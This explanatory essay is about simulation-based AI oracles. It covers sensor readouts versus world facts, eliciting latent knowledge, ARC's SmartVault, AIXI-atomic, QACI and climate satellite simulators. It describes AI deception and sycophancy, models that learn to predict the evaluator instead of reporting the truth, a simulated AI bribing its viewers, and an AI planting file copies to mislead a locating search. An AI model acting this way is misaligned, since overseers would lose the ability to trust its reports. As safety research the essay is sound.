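# Simulated sensor readouts and the world states they are meant to track

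## The idea of reading an instrument inside a simulated world

A simulation-based oracle is a design for answering questions about the world by inspecting a simulated version of it, instead of asking an AI for its opinion. The word "oracle" comes from AI safety research, where it means a confined AI that can only answer questions. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* rates oracles as strictly safer than general AIs, but warns that people can still fall for traps and social engineering in the answers. With a simulation, a person runs a model of the world forward under some plan and looks at the outcome, in the hope that nobody has to take an answer on trust.

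To test a plan in simulation, someone builds or trains a model that computes how the world changes from one moment to the next. They set it to match present conditions, add the plan, and run it to a chosen date. Then they check whether the thing they care about is true in the simulated world.

*Decision Support for Safe AI Design* (Hibbard, 2012) describes an early design of this kind. A learning program observes people and objects, then outputs the most probable program that could have produced its observations. That program becomes the simulated environment, and a proposed AI design runs inside it until a fixed end time. Users then explore the finished run much as they would Google Earth, panning and zooming over the human habitat. They may look only after the run ends because, Hibbard argues, a simulated AI that could reach its viewers earlier might try to bribe them, offering to work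 for them in the real world if they changed its simulated one.

Later proposals put more weight on people understanding the model. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of designs with three parts: a world model that predicts what would follow from an AI's output, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves or bounds how well the output meets the specification. David Dalrymple, writing as davidad, had earlier sketched one such design in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. He wanted a world model that a group of people would understand as well as they understand existing science, but has since marked the draft as largely outdated. Safeguarded AI, the research programme that followed it, has also changed course. ARIA (2025), the British agency that funds the programme, cited the speed of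 frontier AI progress as the reason and moved its effort from specialised AI systems to the modelling toolkit. *Research Agenda: Synthesizing Standalone World-Models* (Thane Ruthenis, 2025) proposes a world model with no agent attached, written in a symbolic language, so that reading it would be like learning a vast codebase and a new physics textbook together.

### Why look instead of asking

An AI's report may be false, and it may also be tailored to what the listener is ready to accept. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) point to mounting evidence of deceptive behaviour in AI systems and to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell users what they want to hear.

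Better feedback during training does not obviously fix this. Suppose developers reward an AI whenever an evaluator judges its answer correct. The AI can get full reward either by reporting what it believes or by reporting what the evaluator would conclude. As long as the evaluator is right about every training question, these two policies give identical answers. They give different answers later, on questions the evaluator would get wrong, such as whether code is correct when it contains a bug too subtle for the engineer who supplied the labels to notice.

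Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved this formally in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. If a training method doesn't favor some equally capable agents over others, it may produce one that predicts the evaluator, even when the training feedback contains no errors. If the evaluator makes mistakes that follow a learnable pattern, every fully capable agent ends up predicting the evaluator.

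Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) had already raised this worry in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). They imagined attaching a question-answering component to a trained predictor. They called the component a "direct translator" if it converts the predictor's own representation of events into human terms, and a "human simulator" if it works out what a person would believe after watching the predicted video. Only the direct translator is useful when the video is misleading.

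The theorem covers only training methods that go by an agent's behaviour, so it doesn't apply to methods that also involve opening a model and reading its variables. Advocates of readable world models are counting on roughly this approach. davidad found it much more plausible that people could come to understand a good enough world model than that they could extract latent knowledge from an AI trained end to end. Dalrymple and colleagues make the related point that checking a rule such as "never give advice you believe to be harmful" would require a reliable way of extracting beliefs from an AI, which is difficult when the AI is a black box.

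### Variables without labels

The world state, *s*, is the full condition of the simulated world at a given moment. The fact of interest, F(*s*), is the property of that state that the question is about, and it is either true or false. If the question is whether a diamond is still in its vault after a plan has finished, F(*s*) is true when the diamond is there.

Someone can have *s* on a disk and still not know F(*s*). The state is an enormous collection of numbers, and in a model learned from data, none of them is labeled with a human word. Ruthenis says of neural networks that we lack the "key" for deciphering them. Ontology identification means finding what in a model's own variables corresponds to a human concept, where an "ontology" is the set of things a model or a person uses to describe the world. ARC uses "ontology identification" a little more narrowly, for the case where the learned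 model does probabilistic inference and the main difficulty is working out how its variables correspond to a person's.

ARC's report gives a small example. A person thinks about the diamond's location in terms of a few options: inside the vault, in a robber's pack, out of the country. The model has nothing like that. It has one variable for each position (*x*, *y*, *z*), and the variable's value is whatever occupies that position. The translation is still easy. Go through the positions, find the one that holds the diamond, and check which of the person's options that position belongs to. If V is the set of positions inside the vault, then

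F(*s*) is true exactly when, for some (*x*, *y*, *z*) in V, the variable at (*x*, *y*, *z*) has the value "diamond".

The example is easy because it supplies V, a list of coordinates that matches what a person means by "inside the vault", and assumes a model in which "diamond" is one of the possible values. If each variable instead recorded only which kind of atom sits at a position, the rule would have to identify a lump of carbon atoms bonded in the right pattern. If the owner cares about this particular diamond, the rule would also have to distinguish it from a substitute made of the same material. The robber's pack would be harder to handle because it moves, so its coordinates can't be fixed in advance. The rule would first have to find the pack, which is harder to define in atoms than a diamond.

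Christiano and colleagues worry most about models whose inner workings match no level of description that a person would recognise, whether atoms, objects or anything between. They do not think a clean mismatch between physical theories is likely. They are also unsure how much of the remaining difficulty of eliciting latent knowledge comes from ontology identification, and say it might be 50% or 5%.

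The amount of this work depends on where the model came from. Engineers who write a flight simulator by hand know which variable is the altitude because they defined it. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models on a scale that runs from a trained black-box simulator, through causal models that human experts have fully audited, to models formally verified against the laws of physics. They accept that hand-building may be impossible for systems that deal with human users, the world economy or sensitive ecosystems, and in those cases a machine has to learn the model. One option on their scale for safety specifications uses neural networks to link human concepts to physical states. Such a network is a learned substitute for F, and someone would have to establish that it had learned the correct link.

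Another response is to build a predictor whose variables are labelled from the start. Bengio and colleagues propose making every variable a natural-language statement that is either true or false, so a person can ask about a hidden fact by stating it in words. They concede that this does not fully solve the problem, because the network that computes the probabilities could encode beliefs that it never expresses as statements.

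### Asking for the readout

Simulated worlds can contain cameras, thermometers and laboratory assays. Reading these instruments is an appealing way to learn about a simulated world because people already know how to do it. The readout h(*s*) is what a simulated instrument records when the world is in state *s*, and the rule h, which turns a world state into a readout, is called the sensor map. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) similarly describe a camera in *Conditioning Predictive Models* as "an operation that maps from the world to some data distribution".

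The proposal is to ask for h(*s*) instead of F(*s*). The appeal is that an instrument's output has a known format, whereas nobody can say in advance how a learned model will represent a diamond. A photograph is a grid of brightness values that a person can look at, and a thermometer reading is a single number. The questioner therefore needs a rule for only one device, rather than for every arrangement of matter that counts as a diamond in a vault, and can then judge the image by eye. Hibbard's design already relies on this approach, recognising simulated people and objects by matching descriptions of them against the images and sounds that the model produces.

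ARC's report illustrates the appeal with an analogy in which aliens who are simulating our universe give us the code, a computer to run it on, and the renderer that turns the running code into video. Working out the code's rules from scratch might have taken tens of thousands of years. With the renderer, we could watch ourselves walking about while the variables change, and ARC thinks the right correspondence might then "click into place" within a few years. The renderer is a sensor map. But the aliens supply the renderer in the analogy, whereas a person facing an unfamiliar model may have to work out which variables represent the camera before they can see any picture.

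Asking what an instrument shows is different from asking about the world itself. Hubinger and colleagues contrast "Is there a diamond in the vault?" with "Does the camera show a diamond in the vault?" A predictive model of the sort they study can be conditioned only on what its cameras observe. They argue that such a model could still be very useful for many tasks, but agree that choosing plans directly by their predicted camera images probably requires some access to the state of the world behind the images. Most people would want to use a simulation-based oracle to choose plans this way.

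### The SmartVault

ARC's standard example is the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond with an array of sensors and actuators too complicated for its owner to operate. A trained predictor takes the camera's video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera would show if the building carried them out. People judge how good such videos look, and a search procedure picks the actions whose predicted video looks best. The owner wants the diamond to stay in place, but some plans would produce video that shows it in place when it is actually gone, and the search can select those plans.

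The predictor outputs only video, but ARC pictures it computing that video in two stages. The first works out what is happening in and around the building, and the second extracts the video from the result. The first stage's result corresponds to *s*, the extraction step to h, and "the diamond is in the vault" to F. Unlike the predictor, a simulation-based oracle lets its users look at *s* whenever they like, which ought to help. But they may not be able to interpret what they find, because the labels are again missing.

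### Two gaps between the reading and the world

A person who trusts a good simulated reading assumes both that the reading reflects the simulated state and that the simulated state reflects what would happen in the real world. These assumptions are easy to confuse, but they are separate. The first fails when h(*s*) looks good although F(*s*) is false, which is the readout gap. The second fails when F(*s*) is true in the simulation but the fact does not hold once somebody carries out the plan in reality, which is the model gap.

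An example from Friedl and colleagues separates errors in the simulation from errors in the instrument. A weather station's wind gauge has jammed and always reads zero. If a simulation perfectly reproduces tomorrow's weather and the jammed gauge, there is no model gap, but the simulated gauge still reads zero in a gale. A better simulation would only predict that zero more reliably.

The model gap can be large even when every instrument works. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if a model goes wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proven safe in the model for *n* steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand and a thousand steps, the guarantee is only about 37%. They also note that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough, since whether a molecule poisons people depends on facts about human cells that nobody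 can deduce from physical law alone. Hibbard's design avoids the model gap because its simulations need not be accurate forecasts. They only show designers the future that a proposed AI predicts it will bring about.

The two sources of error add up in a simple way. Let *r* be the real state that follows if somebody carries out the plan, and let G be the event that the simulated reading is good. Then

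P(F(*r*) is false | G) ≤ P(F(*s*) is false | G) + P(F(*r*) ≠ F(*s*) | G).

The first term on the right is the readout gap and the second is the model gap. Engineers usually work on the model gap, by comparing predictions with what happens and correcting the model. That work can leave the readout gap unchanged. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, reaches the compatible conclusion that predictive accuracy alone does not establish safety, because errors can also enter through observations, the stored state, or the way a system evaluates a predicted outcome.

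Even with a perfectly accurate simulation of the SmartVault, the owner would still have to infer from a picture of a diamond whether the diamond is there. Whether reading a simulated instrument is a useful shortcut depends on two questions. The first is whether it avoids ontology identification, or whether somebody still has to do the same work to find the instrument among the variables and decide what its reading shows. The second is whether more sensors would make the answer reliable if one camera is not enough. Christiano and colleagues thought it sensible to install many independent sensors but were unwilling to rely on them.

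## Finding the camera inside the simulation

Reading a simulated camera requires a sensor map, the rule *h* that turns a world state into a readout. How much work that takes depends on the simulator. A sequence predictor outputs the camera's data directly and nothing else. A physics simulation produces a world state, and someone has to write the rule that computes an image from it. In a learned model, someone must first find the camera among unlabeled variables.

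### A predictor that outputs only the camera's data

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined AIXI in 2000 as an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. Suppose its only sense is a webcam. To choose an action, AIXI has to predict the bits that the webcam will send afterwards, and it does so by running every computer program that could be producing those bits. A program of length *l* bits starts with weight 2⁻ˡ, so short programs count for more, and a program drops out as soon as it gets a bit wrong. The probability of seeing image *x* after action *a* is

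P(*x* | *a*) = W(*x*, *a*) / W,

where W is the total weight of the surviving programs and W(*x*, *a*) is the weight of those that output *x* after *a*.

The simulated readout is easy to find because it is the programs' output. It has the same format as the real webcam's data, since programs that used any other format have already been eliminated. The world state is harder to find because it is represented in a program's working memory, which the program may use in any way. One of the remaining programs may hold an atom-by-atom model of the room, but AIXI's definition doesn't specify what format that model uses or how to count the diamonds in it.

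Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives an extreme case. A program might predict the webcam's output by simulating a large universe in which an advanced civilisation evolves, then giving that civilisation a reason to work out the next bits. To extract the amount of diamond from this program, a rule would have to decode the simulated universe, find the civilisation, decode its members' thinking and locate their concept of diamond. Even then, it would succeed only if they had already worked out how much diamond the outside world contains.

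A person with such a predictor can therefore use it to predict what this webcam will show, but very little else. It doesn't output what a second camera one metre to the left would show. Similarly, a language model outputs the next token (a word or part of a word), and whatever it represents about the events behind the text is in unlabelled internal activations.

### A physics simulation with the camera fixed by hand

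In Yudkowsky's thought experiment AIXI-atomic, the programs may only simulate universes that obey classical physics as people understood it before the discovery of the nucleus. This restriction is meant to give access to the world behind the data. Such a universe consists of atoms and the bonds between them. Each carbon atom is an object of type 6, with a list of the atoms it bonds with. The amount of diamond is then easy to define as the number of type-6 objects whose list contains exactly four other type-6 objects.

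A universe of atoms has positions and bonds, but a webcam delivers bits, and nothing in the physics marks where the observer is. Yudkowsky therefore specifies the sensor map by hand. Every candidate universe contains one computer, which runs AIXI-atomic, and a simple fixed function, which he calls a bridging law, converts the simulated photons that strike the computer's webcam into data of the right format.

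Writing down *h* and F in advance doesn't complete ontology identification, because the real universe is quantum mechanical and the webcam can show experiments that classical atoms can't explain. AIXI-atomic can't adopt quantum mechanics, so it has two kinds of hypothesis left. One adds an exception to the atomic laws for every surprising result. The other keeps the atomic laws simple and places an enormous computer, built out of atoms, in the atomic universe, where it simulates quantum physics and controls the light that reaches the webcam.

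The second hypothesis is shorter once there are enough experiments, although it sounds absurd. Suppose quantum physics takes *q* bits to write down and the giant computer with its wiring takes another *c*. The total stays at *c* + *q* however many experiments there are. If each exception takes *e* bits, the patched atomic laws need *n* × *e* bits after *n* experiments, so they are longer once *n* exceeds (*c* + *q*)/*e*. A hypothesis's weight halves with each extra bit, so the giant computer hypothesis soon has nearly all the weight.

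Under that hypothesis, the readout is right but the diamond count is wrong. The webcam shows the real laboratory because the giant computer simulates it well. The rule for diamonds counts type-6 objects in the atomic universe, so it includes any diamond in the giant computer's hardware but misses the diamond on the laboratory bench, which exists only as a pattern in that computer's memory.

Yudkowsky's worry was about an agent that tries to make diamonds and ends up caring about the wrong universe. For someone who only wants to see the camera image, the example is partly encouraging, because the image stayed correct through a change of physics that broke F. But it also shows the limits of what correct images prove, since every image matched reality even though the state behind it was nothing like what the designers had assumed.

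Designers today know about quantum mechanics and would not make this exact mistake, but Yudkowsky replies that quantum field theory is less than a century old and may rest on something more fundamental. He also expects the problem to appear long before any new physics, when a learning system finds a more efficient way to represent diamonds than its designers had in mind.

The system could learn the sensor map along with the physics. *Building Phenomenological Bridges*, a forum post that grew out of Yudkowsky's notes, shows what goes wrong. Its imaginary reasoner, Cai, sees a sequence of cyan, yellow and magenta fields and supposes that it lives on a three-by-three grid of black, white and grey tiles. Under one hypothesis, black tiles always look cyan, white tiles yellow and grey tiles magenta, but the laws that move the tiles need several exceptions. Under another, a grey tile to the north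 looks like a black one, which complicates the sensor map but reduces the physics to a single law, that adjacent grey and white tiles swap shades.

Both hypotheses fit every colour that Cai has seen, but they differ on which tiles are where and what will happen next. Past data favour a low total complexity for the physics and sensor map together, but don't determine how to divide that complexity between the two. The post points out that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, the whole universe could be a single apricot, with a separate rule linking each of its atoms to some experience. The post still advises against fixing the map permanently, since designers are never completely certain how a machine's data arise from the physical world. Checking that a learned *h* from such a system reproduces old images isn't enough to confirm it.

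### A learned model with no labels

Most current world models learn their variables from data, so nobody specifies the format of the state. The more unfamiliar those variables are, the harder it is to find a camera in the model.

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, John Wentworth (2024) traces most of his disagreement with Yudkowsky to this point. Wentworth thinks the natural abstraction hypothesis is probably right. Under this hypothesis, a capable AI's internal concepts will be close enough to ours that most human concepts have fairly short translations into them that lose little meaning. He gives about a 10–20% chance that Yudkowsky is basically right to expect something far more alien.

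Yudkowsky replied in a comment on the post that he expects the mismatch to vary by subject. He wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI. He expects less agreement on concepts about actions, and the least on concepts that depend on a mind's own workings, such as "easy to understand". Another commenter, who used to work at MIRI, remembered Yudkowsky being fairly optimistic about ontology identification, partly because the idea of carbon atoms in a diamond is so stable.

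If Yudkowsky's ordering is right, a camera should be relatively easy to find. A light-sensitive chip behind a lens is part of the natural world, and anything that predicts images well has to track the light that reaches the chip. The concepts "stolen" and "safe" would be harder to find because they depend on human purposes and conventions.

The discussion also included a case where even an instrument is hard to find. Wentworth described a toy AI that models the whole world directly in quantum fields. Its model contains people, because the fields include them, but it doesn't use the concept of a person in its reasoning. To give it an instruction about people, someone would have to write the instruction in terms of quantum fields.

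Another participant added a philosopher to the example. Suppose developers train this AI to predict the philosopher's remarks, and it gets every one right. It may have learned to track the philosopher's opinions, the sound waves passing through one region of air in the philosopher's room, or the transistors in a computer that stores the philosopher's works. All three give the same answers during training. But an AI that learned to track the sound waves would keep reading the same region of air after the philosopher left the room, when the philosopher's remarks no longer passed through it.

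An opponent in the thread found this implausible because quantum fields are useless for predicting text until the model converts them into words, so training exercises that conversion most. Developers also hold back part of their data as a test, and a model that had come to rely on the air in one room should fail it. The reply was that test data usually come from the same source as the training data and share its accidental features, such as every recording having been made in one room. After training, the AI will also face questions that have no recorded answer, such as what the philosopher would have said about something nobody ever asked.

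A little variety in the recordings defeats the example of the air. If developers record the philosopher in fifty rooms, a rule based on location needs fifty sets of coordinates and a timetable, while a rule that follows the speaker needs neither. Any training method that favours simple rules will then tend towards the speaker rule. But variety only excludes rules based on incidental features that somebody thought to vary. If all fifty recordings went through the same microphone, "what the microphone picks up" fits the data as well as "what the philosopher says".

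That last confusion matters to someone who wanted the philosopher's opinion, but not to someone who wanted a readout, since the microphone's signal is what they asked for. So the opponent's argument is good support for reading instruments but much weaker support for reading facts. A real camera supplies a correct answer for every frame it has recorded, and training on those frames pushes the model towards the right *h*. There is no comparable source of correct answers for F in the cases where the camera is wrong.

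The point about unrecorded answers still applies to simulation-based oracles, whose users ask about plans that nobody has carried out. If a plan involves moving the camera, "the light arriving at this spot" and "the light arriving at this camera" describe different light, and no recorded image shows which one the model computes. Developers could reduce the risk by including plenty of footage from cameras that moved, but they can't do this for every change a future plan might make.

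### Searching for a block of data

A more radical response is to look for something that needs no concept. QACI ("question-answer counterfactual interval") is a proposal from the research group Orthogonal for giving an AI a mathematically exact goal. Leake describes it in *an Evangelion dialogue explaining the QACI alignment plan*, a conversation between anime characters. A person generates a very large random file on a computer and later saves a file containing an answer on the same computer. The mathematics has to locate both files in a complete description of the universe, work out what would have followed if the random file had contained a question, and read the resulting answer.

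QACI borrows from an earlier scheme that would have searched the universe for a pattern representing the AI's user. Leake wanted something less abstract to search for, with guarantees from information theory, and chose raw strings of bits.

The guarantee follows from a counting argument. There are fewer than 2ᵏ⁺¹ programs of at most *k* bits. If a file consists of *n* random bits, and those programs have no access to a copy of it, each has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of producing the file by luck. The chance that any of them does is therefore below 2ᵏ⁺¹⁻ⁿ. In their write-up of the formal version, Leake and Persson set the length of their identifying signatures at 2³¹ bits, or about 268 megabytes. The directions to a particular file on a particular disk might run to millions of bits, but that is still so much shorter than the signature that an accidental match is practically impossible.

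Leake illustrates the search with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. The world state is the set of live cells. A locating program takes the whole grid and returns a string of bits, perhaps by reading along one row from a given cell. If the string equals the file, the program counts as a possible location, and simpler programs get more weight. A program with the file written into it would also return the right string, but it would be as long as the file and so have almost no weight.

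The full version uses pairs of programs, *f* and *g*. The program *f* splits a world state *s* into the file *b* and a remainder τ that contains everything else. The program *g* builds a world state from τ and any replacement file *b*′ of the same length. A pair qualifies only if

*f*(*s*) = (*b*, τ), and *f*(*g*(*b*′, τ)) = (*b*′, τ) for every *b*′,

so that whatever *g* writes into the world, *f* reads back. Qualifying pairs get more weight if they are simple, if they run quickly, and if the altered worlds share most of their past with the original one.

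The program *f* is close to being a sensor map. A real camera could store a long random string next to its pictures, and someone could search a simulated state for that string and read the pictures beside it. This wouldn't require a definition of "camera" or "diamond", and the picture format would be known because human engineers chose it.

Leake expects such searches to go wrong in two ways. In a naive mislocation, the programs find something that matches the file but isn't what the designer meant, and writing a replacement into it produces garbage. For instance, *f* and *g* might find a backup copy that nobody opens. The backup would read back perfectly, but changing it wouldn't affect what anyone does.

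In an adversarial mislocation, an agent deliberately leads the search to a copy of the file instead of the original. Random bits are hard to guess but easy to copy once they exist. An AI that wanted an easier task, or a distant civilisation that wanted influence over the AI, could fill its surroundings with copies placed so that the simplest programs find them first. QACI defends against this by picking the matching world states closest in time to a known starting point and requiring both the question and the answer to come before the AI's launch. Copies made by an attacker who appears later therefore don't affect the result.

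This defence works poorly for simulated sensors because the user of a simulation-based oracle wants a reading from after the plan has run, when everything in the simulated world has had time to act. Locating the camera before the plan starts would avoid the copies, but tracking it through later events requires a rule for what counts as the same camera. Even a correctly located camera can be tampered with.

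QACI precisely defines what it would mean to have found the file, but the definition requires summing over all programs and all possible universes, a calculation nobody can carry out. Leake relies on a future AI to make good guesses about the result.

### Satellite simulators in climate models

Climate scientists routinely write sensor maps, because "cloud" is defined differently in their models and in satellite data. A climate model stores quantities such as the water and ice in each grid cell and the fraction of the cell that is cloudy. A satellite measures light or radar echoes, and the people who process its data count a cloud wherever the signal passes some threshold. Kay (2012), in *COSP*, writes that without a consistent definition it was difficult to compare models with observations, or even with each other.

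The software package COSP deals with this by computing what a satellite would have recorded if it had flown over the model's atmosphere. Swales, Pincus and Bodas-Salcedo (2018), in *The Cloud Feedback Model Intercomparison Project Observational Simulator Package*, describe it as a collection of "satellite simulators" that turn a model's cloud properties into synthetic observations. Each simulator follows one instrument's rules. In the comparisons that Kay presents, two of the satellite records count only clouds with an optical depth (a measure of how strongly a cloud blocks light) above 0.3. A third, from a satellite lidar that sends out laser pulses, counts a cloud where the returning signal is more than five times what clear air would give. COSP applies the same cut-offs to the model, so clouds too thin for the real satellite to detect are left out of both sides of the comparison.

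COSP is a virtual sensor, meaning that it computes a readout from the simulation's variables without any instrument being present in the simulated world. Since the climate model contains no satellite, nothing that happens in the simulated atmosphere can move or damage one. The webcam in AIXI-atomic is an embedded sensor, an object in the simulated world that other things there can touch.

The map has been a clear success. Kay reports that it makes like-for-like comparison possible and works with many kinds of model. The international body that coordinates climate modelling recommended it for the fifth round of its model comparison project, CMIP5. It is still in use. *Cloud Feedback Model Intercomparison Project (CFMIP) Observation Simulator Package*, part of the documentation for the current climate model E3SM, lists simulators for five sets of satellite measurements. Some disagreements remain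 about what counts as cloud. Two of the satellite records differ on thin clouds because one includes partly cloudy pixels, and at the time of Kay's account the simulators didn't reproduce that difference.

The people who wrote this map knew what it mapped from and what it mapped to. The package from Bodas-Salcedo, Dufresne and colleagues (2009) can't find a model's clouds by itself. It comes with an example of how to connect a model's variables to the package's inputs, and each modelling group writes its own version, stating which array holds the cloud water, which holds the ice, and so on. This step is ontology identification, and it takes little effort because the modellers created and named the arrays. With an unlabelled learned model, nobody would know which variables to connect.

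In the same field, simulated and real readouts can match well even when the simulated state is wrong. The fraction of sunlight that clouds reflect back to space is roughly the fraction of the area they cover multiplied by their reflectivity. If real clouds cover 40% of a stretch of ocean and reflect half the light that hits them, they send back 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% of the sunlight. A model whose clouds cover 25% of the ocean and reflect 80% of the light also gives 20%, so an instrument that records only the total would give the same reading for both.

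Real models make errors of this type, in a pattern climate scientists call "too few, too bright". Konsta, Dufresne and Ogura (2022) used COSP output to examine low clouds over tropical oceans in six models from the next round of the comparison project, CMIP6. They compared the models with data from two satellite instruments, one that shows where clouds are and another that measures how much light they reflect. The models still had the bias. They exaggerated reflectance most where cloud cover was low, and they produced no optically thin clouds. Črnivec, Cesana and Pincus (2023), in *Evaluating the Representation of Tropical Stratocumulus and Shallow Cumulus Clouds*, also found that the bias persisted in CMIP6. Over the Southern Ocean, one type of low cloud now occurs too often and reflects too little, and these opposite errors also partly cancel.

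Errors can also offset each other inside a single cloud. The optical depth τ of a cloud of water droplets is approximately

τ ≈ 3*L* / (2ρ*r*),

where *L* is the mass of liquid water above each square metre, ρ is the density of water and *r* is the typical droplet radius. In one regional comparison with satellite data, CMIP6 models had about 20% too little water and droplets about 11% too small. Smaller droplets block more light for the same amount of water, so the formula gives 0.80/0.89 ≈ 0.90 of the correct optical depth. Two errors of 20% and 11% have become one of roughly 10%. That remaining error largely cancelled against an error in cloud cover, and the models' total effect of clouds on sunlight came out about right.

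Climate scientists caught these errors because they had separate measurements of cloud cover, brightness and droplet size, and because real satellites had already taken the readings that the models were simulating. A simulation-based oracle that forecasts the result of a new plan has no real reading to compare with its forecast.

### Stating the fact directly

The alternative is to leave out the instrument and write F(*s*) as a condition on the model's own variables. davidad's architecture relies on this, with a verifier that checks plans against conditions written in the formal world model's own terms. For the diamond, the condition might be

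N(*s*ₜ) ≥ 0.99 × N(*s*₀) for every time *t* until the plan ends,

where N(*s*) is the number of carbon atoms inside the vault that bond with four other carbon atoms, *s*₀ is the state at the start and *s*ₜ is the state at time *t*.

Even this short formula involves many decisions. It ignores atoms on the diamond's surface, which have fewer than four carbon neighbours. The 0.99 threshold allows for a small chip but not a large one. The formula can't detect a substitute stone of the same size, and it doesn't specify which positions count as inside the vault if the building shifts. Each of these issues can be resolved, but a person has to think of it first. The presence of a diamond is about as simple as facts of interest get, and a condition for "nobody was harmed" would be far longer.

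In return, a bad plan can no longer pass the check by producing a false picture. The check doesn't use the camera's picture, so a plan that empties the vault and tapes a photograph over the lens fails.

The main objection is that the formal model must then contain every way a display can be subverted, because real plans depend on displays. Suppose a plan has a guard watch a monitor and lock the doors if the diamond disappears. If monitors in the model always show the truth, the verifier can prove that this plan keeps the diamond safe. In the real world, a thief can play the guard a recording, which the valid proof doesn't cover because the model omits that possibility. The same problem affects any plan in which people or machines respond to an instrument, and few large plans avoid this.

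A learned simulator may learn the trick with the recording from its training data without anyone listing it. This improves its forecasts but makes its simulated cameras less trustworthy, because a search over plans can now find plans that use the trick. The trick widens the model gap when a formal model omits it, and the readout gap when a rich learned model with a simulated monitor includes it. Stating F directly in a rich model would avoid both problems, but in a learned model that again requires finding the diamond among unlabelled variables.

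### Whether a learned model contains the state at all

All of this assumes that a learned model contains the facts in some form. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, give exact conditions for it. Let *f*(*s*, *a*) now be the true next state after action *a*. Let *r*(*s*) be the model's internal representation of *s*, which it computes from observations, and let *m* be the model's own rule for predicting the next representation. They call the model faithful if

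*m*(*r*(*s*), *a*) = *r*(*f*(*s*, *a*)) for every state and action,

and if *r* never gives two different states the same representation. The first condition requires that predicting inside the model give the same result as letting the world move on and then representing it. Under the second, the representation determines the whole state, and therefore F(*s*).

They tested three kinds of learned model on a pendulum, a pole balanced on a moving cart, and a two-jointed arm, each with a state of only three to six numbers. After training the models on images, they trained separate decoders to recover the true state from the internal representation. Position errors were mostly between 0 and 7% of the error a decoder gets from scrambled data. Velocity errors were higher, at 3 to 22%, because a single image doesn't show how fast anything is moving.

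Success at a task was a poor guide to what a model contained. In one variant of the cart task, a model given a single image and the true starting velocities scored 865 points, against 878 for a version trained on the true state. Yet when it predicted thirty steps ahead, its predictions accounted for only 5% of the variation in the representations that real observations produced. Of the three models, the researchers found none that solved its task by modelling the dynamics faithfully.

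In another experiment relevant to unfamiliar variables, they scrambled the true state of the cart and pole and gave the model the result instead of images. The scrambling used a reversible mathematical transformation, so no information was lost. The model still learned the task with one layer of scrambling but failed with two or three, and its position errors rose from about 0.5% to more than 1.5%. So a model can receive everything it needs to work out the state and still not represent it well. The paper presents its results as counterexamples from simple settings, and larger models may do better.

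Even if a model met both conditions, its variables would have no labels. Suppose we apply any reversible relabelling φ to the internal representation, replacing *r* with φ∘*r* and *m* with the rule that undoes φ, applies *m*, and applies φ again. The new model makes exactly the same predictions and satisfies both conditions if the old one did. Faithfulness therefore guarantees that the diamond's location is somewhere in the variables, but doesn't determine where. The decoders found positions and velocities because the researchers could train them on the simulator's true state, using about 80,000 labelled moments for each system. For a real vault, nobody has labels for the cases that matter most, in which every instrument is wrong.

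### What finding the camera leaves undone

A questioner can get F from a readout without recovering the whole state, as long as all the states the plan could lead to that share a readout also share a value of F. Some rule for interpreting the readout then gives the right answer every time. Otherwise, no such rule exists, and the missing information has to come from the state or from another instrument.

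The amount of ontology identification needed to get a readout from a simulated camera depends mainly on whether the camera existed during training. If the model was trained on real footage from the camera, training has already located that camera in the model, but someone still has to make sure the model keeps following it when a plan changes its surroundings. For a new camera in a place that no camera ever covered, someone would have to identify space, light and surfaces in the model's variables, which is a smaller job than identifying diamonds but still a large one. It may also be impossible. A model that learned only what helped it predict its training footage may not represent light inside a vault that never appeared in that footage, in which case a virtual camera there would have nothing to record.

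Finding the camera might also help with finding the diamond. Yudkowsky suggests identifying diamonds as the causes of pictures of diamonds. This needs a model with explicit cause-and-effect relations between its parts, which the arbitrary programs AIXI uses don't have. In a suitable model, one could trace backwards from the camera's image to whatever produced it, which is similar to ARC's idea of looking for the reason behind a good reading. But a picture has many causes, including the lens, the lamp and, in a bad case, a photograph of a diamond. Yudkowsky would have the system refer such ambiguities to its programmers, who would have to recognise the diamond among the candidates.

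## How a good reading can hide a missing diamond

Suppose the owner of the SmartVault has found the camera among the simulation's variables, and the simulation is accurate enough that there is no model gap. The owner runs a plan to its end, looks at the picture *h*(*s*) and concludes that the diamond is safe. This verdict is J(*h*(*s*)), where J stands for the owner's judgement. It can differ from F(*s*), the fact the owner wanted to know, because of something that happens at the pedestal, at the camera, in the cable behind it or in the owner's own head.

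### From the pedestal to the viewer

Part of the vault is outside the camera's view. Suppose the diamond is kept overnight in a steel drawer inside the pedestal, and the owner counts a shut drawer in a quiet room as a good picture. Thieves drill in from behind and empty the drawer. The simulated state now has air where the diamond was, but no light from inside the drawer reaches the lens, so every pixel has the value it would have had without the theft.

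The owner can remove this blind spot by keeping the diamond on top of the pedestal in full view, but the thieves can then swap it for a replica. The state now has zirconium and oxygen atoms where there used to be carbon, but the camera records only light, and the replica sends almost the same light to the lens. Nobody has touched the camera, and its picture is a faithful record of the light in the room, so an engineer who examined it would find nothing wrong. Checking the camera for interference therefore can't establish whether the diamond is there.

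A rule for F also has to decide which replacements count as robbery. Christiano and colleagues treat quickly swapping the diamond for a replica as a clear case of undetectable robbery, but not slowly replacing its atoms, one by one over many years, with other carbon atoms. The picture would look the same in both cases.

Thieves without a replica can tamper with the camera. They might mount a small screen in front of the lens that plays old footage of the diamond, or replace the light-sensitive chip with one that holds a stored image. The world state then includes the screen, or electrical charges on the chip that don't correspond to the light falling on it. The readout contains only the resulting picture, which shows a diamond.

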